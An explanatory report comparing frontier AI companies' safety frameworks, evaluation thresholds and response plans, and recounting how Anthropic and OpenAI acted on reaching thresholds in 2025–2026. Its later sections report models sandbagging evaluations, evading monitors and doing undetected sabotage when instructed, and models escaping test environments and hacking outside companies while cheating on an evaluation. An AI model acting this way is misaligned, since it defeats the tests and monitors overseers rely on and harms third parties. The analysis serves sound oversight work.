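The policy's most exact rules concern publication. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models and the riskiest models it uses internally. The report must discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether Anthropic believes it is meeting the matching recommendation, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

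These rules pass most of the five-part test, but they require a report rather than a change to the model. Anthropic could conclude in a report that a model falls short of the recommended standard and still release it without violating the policy. However, the company would have to admit this publicly and explain its reasons. At least 200 employees would see the unredacted report, so differences between it and the public version would be hard to hide.

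The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and the plans that follow from it. Normally they only have to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. But if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create the risk, both the board and the trust must approve the report. On this point Anthropic's rule is stricter than OpenAI's, because someone other than the chief executive must agree before the company relies on an argument it may find tempting.

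Anthropic must get an outside review of a whole report when the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The trust can also request a review at other times. About once a year, another outside organization checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. That check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass it in a year when it released a dangerous model, as long as it published its reports as required.

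### Google DeepMind's levels and xAI's numbers

The main thresholds in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026, are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. *Frontier Safety*, a summary on Google DeepMind's website, says the company will "implement protocols" to detect when a model reaches one of these levels and "prepare proactive mitigation plans" for dealing with the risk when that happens. It will involve outsiders "where required or appropriate".

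A requirement to "prepare" a plan is useful because it applies before a model reaches the threshold, and a company with a plan ready is less likely to improvise when it gets a worrying result. But the requirement doesn't by itself oblige the company to carry out the plan, and a reader still needs to check what the plan contains and who can set it aside.

Version 3.1 also added an earlier stage, the Tracked Capability Level. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches this level triggers "proportionate" assessment and mitigation while the risk is significant but not yet critical. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks to level 2+, which is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-government groups. Google DeepMind (2025) had already written that it applied safeguards before models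 reached its critical thresholds, and the earlier stage adds that practice to the framework. The company also has a duty to assess risk by making "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, took a different approach in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It set numerical limits for release. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests that xAI wants it to refuse. It must also have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models under pressure will state things that they believe to be false.

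These numerical limits are easier to check than "sufficiently minimize", because two people who ran the same test would usually agree on whether a model had passed. But a precise limit can still be lax. If each attempt to get a forbidden answer had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer may not be enough to build a weapon, but attackers can try more than once. The limit on dishonesty would allow a model that lied in 49 percent of the test's cases. A reader would want to know how much harm each limit allows before relying on it.

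xAI's wording becomes looser when it turns to emergencies. If keeping a system running would make a catastrophe substantially more likely, xAI "may" shut it down temporarily. The company has thus set a numerical limit for a routine test before release but kept full discretion for the most serious case. Some discretion is reasonable in an emergency, because shutting down a system that many people depend on can also cause harm. A firmer rule could still name the person who must decide and give them a deadline.

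### The frameworks side by side

| Company and threshold | Operative words | When | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Models "are required to have" effective safeguards | Security during development, most other safeguards before release | Act |
| OpenAI, Critical | "Halt" further development | Until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | Act |
| Anthropic, known weapons | "Will maintain or improve on" existing protections | Continuously | Act |
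| Anthropic, new weapons | "Will apply" protections to more uses | No date given | Act |
| Anthropic, sabotage | "Will detail" abilities, monitoring and risk | Every three to six months | Assess and publish |
| Anthropic, AI research | "Will" do security research, monitor development and publish findings | No date for most of the work | Act, assess and publish |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels | "Prepare" mitigation plans | Before a model reaches the level | Prepare to act |
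| xAI, release | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered, dishonesty below 1 in 2 | Before release | Act |
| xAI, emergency | "May" shut down the system | No date given | None |

Anthropic uses "will" for nearly everything in the company column of its table, so readers need the full text to tell whether a given "will" states a rule or a target. The column summarizes other documents, including a Frontier Safety Roadmap whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic can change those goals, though it will "strive to avoid" lowering them merely because it has failed to reach them.

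A requirement can also be weakened by other clauses in the same document. OpenAI requires safeguards at its High threshold, but it may adjust them under certain conditions if a competitor releases a comparable model without similar protection. Anthropic may change the specifics of its existing protections as long as the replacements are at least as robust. The table leaves out dangers for which a company has no threshold. For example, it has no Anthropic row for cyberattacks, which are one of OpenAI's three categories.

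None of these documents has a fallback as simple as the emergency call on the hospital chart. OpenAI and Anthropic both let employees report suspected violations and promise to investigate. This may eventually correct a failure, but only if someone notices the problem and is willing to accuse their employer. A simple fallback would be to keep the model unreleased unless named people have signed a statement that the safeguards work.

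### How graders scored twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, graded all twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks and how it governs that process. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

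The criteria include something close to a committed response. A company should state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards, and commit to pausing if it cannot meet the standard.

Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could do much better by adopting one another's practices. The gap between the median and this combined best score was widest in governance, where the two were 20 and 75 percent.

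Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for dangers nobody had yet identified. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. For the risk of losing control of an AI system, companies mostly described research they hoped to do, not safeguards. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

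Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who could veto a decision. They accept that this may be practical while the science is uncertain. Anthropic similarly argues that its own policy would be too rigid if it fixed a list of controls for future models. Uncertainty is a good reason not to specify a particular classifier two years ahead, but a much weaker reason to leave out who decides or by when, since neither depends on a scientific discovery.

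One reason for some caution about the grades is that Campos, who worked on the grading, also co-wrote the earlier proposal that the benchmark comes from. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, that they graded whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that companies may behave better or worse than their documents suggest. A low score therefore shows that a company has made few commitments that outsiders can hold it to, not that its models are dangerous.

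Some of the scores are also for versions that companies have since replaced. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Google DeepMind updated its framework in April. Anthropic's new version might score higher for its rules on outside review and lower for specifying fewer safeguards in advance, but it would need to be graded again to determine whether its total has risen or fallen.

A framework's wording now has legal consequences, because California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, Stelling and colleagues report, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that continues development can violate a promise to halt, but it can hardly violate a statement that it "may" halt. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write "may" unless regulators also set minimum standards for what a framework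 must promise.

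## Writing a response plan that covers ambiguous results

The safety frameworks attach safeguards to thresholds, which works best when testers can tell whether a model has reached one, but often they cannot. When Anthropic (2026) explained in February why it had rewritten its policy, it reported that thresholds set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but staff were still unsure whether the models had passed it.

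Biology was Anthropic's main example. The company's models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had hoped to use its thresholds to persuade governments and competitors to act, but its own uncertainty left it with a weak case.

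Anthropic's published results support this explanation, though the company has an interest in it because ambiguity was one of its reasons for loosening its policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September, describes three kinds of automated test of whether the model could help with known biological weapons. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, far above the experts' average of 0.221. In the last test, the model had to design DNA fragments that get past screening at companies that make DNA. It met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, and even the lower level of concern required all ten. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may" cross the threshold.

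Small differences can also come from the test itself. When Anthropic updated its version of the image test, two older models switched order although neither had changed. Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59.

Asking a model more questions reduces only the random error in its score. It doesn't show whether a model that answers virology questions could help someone make a weapon, or whether a more skilled tester would have got better answers from it. A response plan therefore has to work while both of these remain uncertain.

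### Two burdens of proof

When test results are ambiguous, the company's response depends on what testers are required to show. Under a ruled-in standard, the company applies full safeguards only once testers have shown that the model has the dangerous capability, so an ambiguous result leads to no action. Under a ruled-out standard, the same result leads to full safeguards, which stay in place until testers have shown that the model lacks the capability.

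METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for companies to adapt, uses the ruled-out standard. It requires safeguards if a model has a dangerous capability or if the company "cannot establish reasonably strong evidence" that the model does not. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the company moved to a similar standard in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require an affirmative case that its models were far enough from each threshold.

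Under the formula for the action threshold, the ruled-out standard is better whenever a missed danger is much worse than needless safeguards. A company that waits to add safeguards until it is 90 percent sure a model is dangerous treats needless safeguards as nine times as bad as a missed danger.

A ruled-in standard also rewards weak testing. Suppose a score of 70 percent indicates danger, and the company acts only if the whole 95 percent error range is above 70. A model then has to score 79 percent to trigger action on a test with 100 tasks, but 88 percent on a test with 25, so the company can delay action by testing less. Under a ruled-out standard, the company must act unless the whole range is below 70. To avoid acting, it needs the model to score 60 percent or less on the 100-task test, but 48 percent or less on the 25-task test, so it benefits from testing more.

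The main objection to the ruled-out standard is that it eventually applies to every model. As models improve, testers can rule out less and less, and the safeguards become permanent. This is tolerable for a classifier that blocks a few extra biology questions, but much harder to accept for a halt in training, which could last for years because nobody could show that the model lacks the capability. A company can reasonably use the ruled-out standard for safeguards that do little harm when they turn out to be unnecessary, and require stronger evidence before it halts. METR's template is stricter and requires a company to halt until it can either rule out the capability or supply the safeguards.

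Honest testers may still lean toward finding that a model is below the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that showing a model has crossed the threshold for new biological weapons takes evidence about the whole process from design to release, which nobody can ethically test. To conclude that the model has not crossed it, a tester only needs to point to one step that looks weak.

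A model's failure at one step can be good evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability, but METR's template sets two conditions. The step must be a prerequisite for the capability, and the model must still fail after testers have tried as hard to make it succeed as a malicious person with full access might, for instance by retraining it on harmful tasks and giving it the best available tools.

Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the threshold for new weapons meets the first condition better than the second. The company cites weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch, all of which would plausibly stop a weapons team. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the conclusion but objects that it depends on perhaps fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check. The review also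 estimates that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources on one automated task. Anthropic applied its expanded biology safeguards anyway, as it had with Mythos 5. That was cautious, but Anthropic did it at its own discretion, as the LessWrong post observed about Mythos 5.

### Evidence that a plan has to handle

Automated tests are cheap and quick, but they stop being informative once models reach the top of the scale. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached its ceiling and used simulated people as targets. Those are fair reasons for doubt, but a response plan also needs to specify what the company will do after an inconclusive result. *Parv Mahajan's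 Shortform* argues that when automated tests stop being informative, a company should run a fast test with human participants or state its uncertainty plainly, instead of guessing.

Trials with people resemble the real danger more closely. In a trial of Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates, teamed with specialists in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Two of the five teams included experts in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the experts' plans from the others, and the best team without such an expert beat one of the expert teams on every measure. The model had apparently made up for much of the missing expertise, though five teams is a very small sample and protecting a crop differs from making a weapon.

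Experts who judge a model directly can disagree widely. Two of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's. A third gave it 0, the score for help that adds nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search. A plan that relies on expert ratings should therefore specify in advance whether the highest, middle or lowest rating counts.

Companies also survey their own staff. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research. Most of its tests for this were no longer informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*. Even if 16 randomly chosen people all give the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues could still disagree. METR (2026) criticized the survey's size, framing and coarse answer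 options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

### Early warning levels and margins

An early warning level is a score set below the real threshold, at which the company starts a less demanding response than its full one. METR's template has companies publish two scores for each dangerous capability, one below which they are confident that a model lacks the capability and one they would expect from a model that has it. A result between the two is ambiguous, and the company can plan a separate response for it, much as NEWS2 requires a nurse's assessment at low scores and an emergency team at 7.

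Some results will also straddle the warning level, but mistakes at that level are less serious. A company that starts building a safeguard too early wastes some engineering time, whereas a mistake at the real threshold could lead it to sell a dangerous model. The LessWrong post recommends basing warning levels on things a company can measure, such as how long people take to finish a laboratory task with the model's help or how often they have to correct it. Once a model reaches the warning level, the company would have to justify not acting. The post leaves setting the levels to people with more expertise.

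Anthropic created something similar in 2024, when it turned a threshold for autonomous abilities into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would get further tests, and the company would speed up work on stronger safeguards without having to apply them yet. Anthropic had decided that abilities at that level did not require those safeguards. That decision may well have been right, but when a company downgrades a threshold, outsiders should check whether a model was about to reach it.

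The gap between the two levels has to be wide enough to allow for tests that underestimate a model, which can happen when testers use poor prompts or the model refuses to answer. Anthropic ran many of its biology tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training, and even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. They warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release as a result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A margin of a few points covers a model that does slightly worse when it notices a test, but testers need separate checks for deliberate failure, because a model that fails on purpose could hide more ability than any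 margin covers.

Finally, the gap has to be large enough to cover progress made before the next test. Under METR's template, a company repeats the full evaluation every six months, and whenever a model uses four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) of the last one tested. Anthropic used to test every three months but found that this left teams too little time to improve the tests. In 2024 it also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between its models and its thresholds, because the science was too immature to justify a precise number. That uncertainty is a good reason to revise the number often, but the company still needs some margin.

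### METR's template for companies behind the frontier

METR wrote its template for companies whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. These companies can keep using cheap tests as long as their models stay below set scores for general ability and warning levels for dangerous abilities, and have no special training on chemical or biological data. METR leaves the scores blank but gives reference points. For instance, on one multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79 percent and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73.1 percent.

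If any of these conditions fails, a designated person or team tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the company that stricter measures apply immediately. The company then runs the full evaluation, and an internal committee and an outside organization decide which dangerous capabilities they can rule out. If the company cannot confirm within four weeks that its security is good enough for the model, it halts frontier development until it can. Because putting off the decision leads to a halt, executives have a reason to decide on time.

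The template is weaker on cyberattacks, where a company only has to study the danger and "consider" safeguards. Its example scores come from models released in 2024, so a company using it now would need newer scores. METR also cautions that the stricter measures may be inadequate for companies with the most advanced models.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company tests models on 100 harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a biological weapon. Its specialists estimate that a model that could give a novice dangerous help would complete about 70. A new model completes 66. The 95 percent error range, which allows only for chance, runs from 57 to 75, so it includes the threshold of 70.

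The company allows 8 points for faults in its testing, because outside specialists once got 5 points more from one of its models than its own staff had, and another model scored 3 points lower on tasks it could easily recognize as a test. It therefore requires safeguards unless a score's whole error range is below 62. Its models have been gaining about 2 points a month and it tests every six months, so it allows another 12 points for progress between tests and sets its warning level at 50.

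| Band and score | Action | Owner | Deadline | Default if nobody decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out: whole range below 50 (score 0 to 40) | Allow release, test again in six months | Head of testing | Sign the result within 5 days | No release | Score, methods, signature |
| Warning: range reaches 50 but not 62 (41 to 52) | Allow release, start building safeguards | Head of safeguards | Staffed plan within 14 days | Release stops on day 15 | Plan, budget, forecast of future scores |
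| Unresolved: range reaches 62 but is not all above 70 (53 to 78) | Turn on safeguards before release, run a larger test | Safety director | Larger test within 28 days | Counts as ruled in from day 29 | Evidence on both sides, any dissent |
| Ruled in: whole range above 70 (79 to 100) | Stop release and further training until outside reviewers approve the safeguards and security | Chief executive | Within 24 hours | Security team stops both | Time of the stop, reviewers' findings |

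Each owner has a named deputy. Before anyone sees the score, the head of testing checks whether the test worked. The test counts as unresolved if more than 5 tasks did not run properly, or if the model mentioned being tested in its written reasoning for more than 5 tasks.

The score of 66 is unresolved, so the safety director has to turn on the safeguards before release and order a larger test. The model scores 64 percent on the larger test of 400 tasks, with a range of 59 to 69. The product team argues that the model is safe because the whole range is now below 70. They may be right, but the range still reaches 62, so the safeguards stay on. The company can release the model with the safeguards on without settling the argument first.

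Suppose the model had scored 48 instead, with a range of 38 to 58. This is a warning, and the company can release the model with its existing protections. But with scores rising 2 points a month, its models will reach the unresolved band in two and a half months, and the safeguards take five months to build. A model finished at that point will have to wait another two and a half months for its safeguards if work on them starts now, or five months if the company waits for an unresolved result before starting.

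A score of 38 would normally rule out the danger, but the software crashed on 30 of the 100 tasks and recorded each crash as a failure. The model completed 38 of the 70 tasks that ran, or 54 percent, and might have completed as many as 68 if all 100 had run. The software treated missing data as reassuring evidence, as Anthropic did when it counted the missing survey answer. The head of testing finds the crashes before seeing the score, so the result counts as unresolved and the safety director has 28 days to get a valid one.

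This plan will sometimes put safeguards on harmless models because the unresolved band is wide. Using 400 tasks from the start would narrow the band from 53–78 to about 57–74. A more serious weakness is that 70 is the specialists' estimate, and if it is 10 points too high, every other line is too high as well. The company should be able to correct the estimate, but not after seeing an inconvenient score. METR's template requires a committee to approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company to publish the change.

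### The same plan with the responses left blank

Suppose the company keeps the same test, margins and bands but never decides what to do about each result.

| Band | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | 0 to 40 | |
| Warning | 41 to 52 | |
| Unresolved | 53 to 78 | |
| Ruled in | 79 to 100 | |

If the model scores 66, the testers correctly report that the result is unresolved, and the executives call a meeting. By then everyone knows the launch date, and the easiest argument is that 66 is less than 70. If the model scores 48, nobody is assigned to build the safeguards, so the work probably won't start until a later model needs them. If the software crashes, the head of testing reports that the test was invalid and asks for another, but nothing in the plan stops the product team from releasing the model in the meantime.

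## What AI companies did when thresholds were reached

AI companies have had to act on results as unclear as the hypothetical score of 66. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each announced that they had reached one of their thresholds, were close to it, or could no longer rule out having reached it. They had usually promised a response beforehand, so outsiders can compare the promise with what the companies did. The companies also held models back when no threshold required it, and critics have accused OpenAI of releasing a model without a promised safeguard.

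### The early triggers

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with what it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Its policy at the time required them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it was applying the protections because it could no longer rule the possibility out, as it had for earlier models. On the day of release, it had working classifiers to block dangerous requests about such weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights.

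In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI outlined plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing and work with outside experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A month later it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High, though it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The safeguards for that level were running at launch.

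Google DeepMind sets early warning alerts below its Critical Capability Levels. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert for cyberattacks, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, reached the alert for chemical and biological weapons, and Google released it with extra safeguards. These responses were easier for the company than holding back a model, which is reasonable because the alerts are meant to leave time to prepare.

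As far as outsiders can tell, all of these companies kept their promises. But they generally announced the trigger and the response together, when they launched or documented a product. Outsiders could see that the safeguards were in place by release, but not how long the company had known about the result.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI added protections against people who might use the model for attacks, and says it has strengthened them with each later launch.

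Within days, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without protection against the model's own misbehavior, which OpenAI's framework also calls for at the High level in cybersecurity. If so, OpenAI would have violated its framework and therefore California's Senate Bill 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring this protection only when a model with High cyber ability can also work autonomously for long periods, and it did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex could. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

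The dispute is about which result triggers the action, the first question in the five-part test. OpenAI's reading has some basis, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to do damage. But OpenAI wrote the clause, judged the model's autonomy and decided what the clause meant while it had a product to launch. If it had settled the meaning before testing, it would have been clear whether the Midas Project's complaint was valid.

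### Astra's 27 days

On the evening of August 6, 2026, after a few days of test results and expert advice, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its unreleased model Astra. It announced this the next day. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, and it had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training and tests, so that security staff could interrupt dangerous activity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

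In its framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The actual pause was narrower, because work that met the new requirements continued. But OpenAI acted 25 days earlier than the framework's wording required. The promise applies only once a model has reached Critical, and OpenAI did not make that finding until September 1, in the same post that described the required safeguards. Read literally, the framework would have allowed the halt to start and end that day.

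The pause was still holding up work on August 18, when OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were waiting for engineers to move them into more secure environments. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored, which included models other than Astra.

Meanwhile, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test with 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack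 that took effect when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra Critical and said its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safety training, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Other safeguards might catch some of the remaining 8.5 percent, but those failures are a reason not to rely on refusals alone. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. The threshold therefore affected both when the model was released and who could use which abilities.

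OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack on its own initiative. It gave models very difficult hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding computer systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but a model that recognizes a trap might behave differently elsewhere.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that when testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage that the company's internal monitors missed. Astra was also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

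Two days earlier, OpenAI had written that its safeguards must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model. Whether Astra met that standard depends on how much weight one gives to tests in which people ask the model to hide. OpenAI treats monitoring as a second layer of defense behind the model's good behavior, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions. That is a reasonable argument for release, but OpenAI published no detection rate that Astra's monitors had to reach, so outsiders cannot check whether they did.

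### What caused the two-week training pause

OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, but the Astra threshold may not have been the reason, because the pause followed a security incident. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though Astra was not involved. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing.

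OpenAI's accounts of the pause differ in emphasis. On August 18, it said that the attack and the preliminary evidence about Astra had made its safety work more urgent, then described the pause as part of a temporary slowdown. The same day, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On September 1, it said it had paused after the attack to make its training systems more secure.

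| Action | Cause, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face attack |
| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Both events in the August account, mainly the attack in the September account |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | The Astra threshold |
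| Monitored all use of Astra with tools | The Astra threshold |
| Held back its largest planned training run until August 28 | A need for better safeguards and evidence of alignment, without one stated cause |

The attack explains the two-week pause better than the evidence about Astra does. The pause covered OpenAI's latest models intended for release, while the framework's commitment to halt applies only to the model that reached the threshold. OpenAI's work during the pause, such as isolating networks and expanding monitoring, also addressed weaknesses the attack had exposed. But OpenAI did not say in its August and September posts exactly when the pause began and ended, so the evidence about Astra may have prolonged it or affected its scope.

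Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused aspects of development over safety concerns. Gioino notes that in late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. Anthropic's Claude models had also hacked three companies during tests that ran without the monitoring and classifiers Anthropic uses on its public versions.

A safety framework that ties most of its safeguards to release will miss dangers that arise during testing. A company can have accurate scores and respond to them reliably, and still cause harm while running its next evaluation. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argued at a briefing that the tests companies publish may not represent the conditions in which they use their models.

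### Anthropic's AI research threshold

For months, Anthropic's assessments moved closer to its AI research threshold, which can be reached if the pace of AI progress doubles. In July 2026, the company judged in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross the threshold. In August, it still estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported.

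Anthropic let METR compare the public report with a private version and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that METR calculated an implied acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the private report. That estimate is so close to 2 that small choices about the baseline could determine which side of the threshold it falls on. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

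The final steps came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Zinner traced through its filings:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10, it stated that it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

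On November 6, between the last two filings, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on METR's public findings. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. That is compatible with the filing a day later, because the card assessed one model and the filing relied partly on forecasts about other models.

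Anthropic's policy lets it declare the threshold met on the basis of a forecast. This can help the company act in time, because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them. But forecasts are hard for outsiders to check, and this one was especially hard to check because the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much faster it expected progress to become. Anthropic had also redacted its forecasts from METR's broader assessment.

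Anthropic's promises for this threshold were mostly about security research, monitoring and reporting. The November 10 filing said that Anthropic was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Some of the promised work may already have been under way. Most of it has no deadline, so nobody can yet show that Anthropic is late.

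A public offering may have prompted more disclosure from Anthropic than its safety policy did. Investors can sue a company that leaves out important information when it sells shares. The policy required reports on AI research risk, but when Anthropic crossed the threshold, the policy did not require it to announce this where the public would look.

### The pauses announced on November 30

Twenty days after that filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was slowing down. News coverage tended to run together three separate decisions:

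| Decision | Stated reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the general release of new frontier models | Classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough | When Anthropic has improved the classifiers |
| Delay full internal use of a frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Anthropic described the delay in the past tense, without dates |
| Delay training of the next-generation model | Security of the weights, and alignment | After at least six weeks, longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory |

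News reports differed on what Anthropic's six-week delay covered. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied it to the model's release, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, applied it to training. In the sentence about releases that Johnson quotes, Amodei gave a condition instead of a date. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also described a pause on general release, but the summary did not say that this pause would last six weeks.

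Neither Johnson nor Nolan reports that Amodei linked these pauses to the determination about Anthropic's research threshold. The two overlap in subject, since the threshold concerns AI that speeds up the development of its successors and Amodei's proposals that day included limits on this. Nolan reports that he called the decision proactive and said no safety or security incident had triggered it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the voluntary actions as first steps toward following the legislation he wants.

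Anthropic's policy promises a delay past the research threshold in two situations, but neither news report says that Anthropic invoked this promise. Unless it did, the pauses count as improvised, even if worry about the same danger contributed to them.

According to Nolan, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It also planned to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, so Anthropic's planned wait is less than a quarter of the shortest he proposed.

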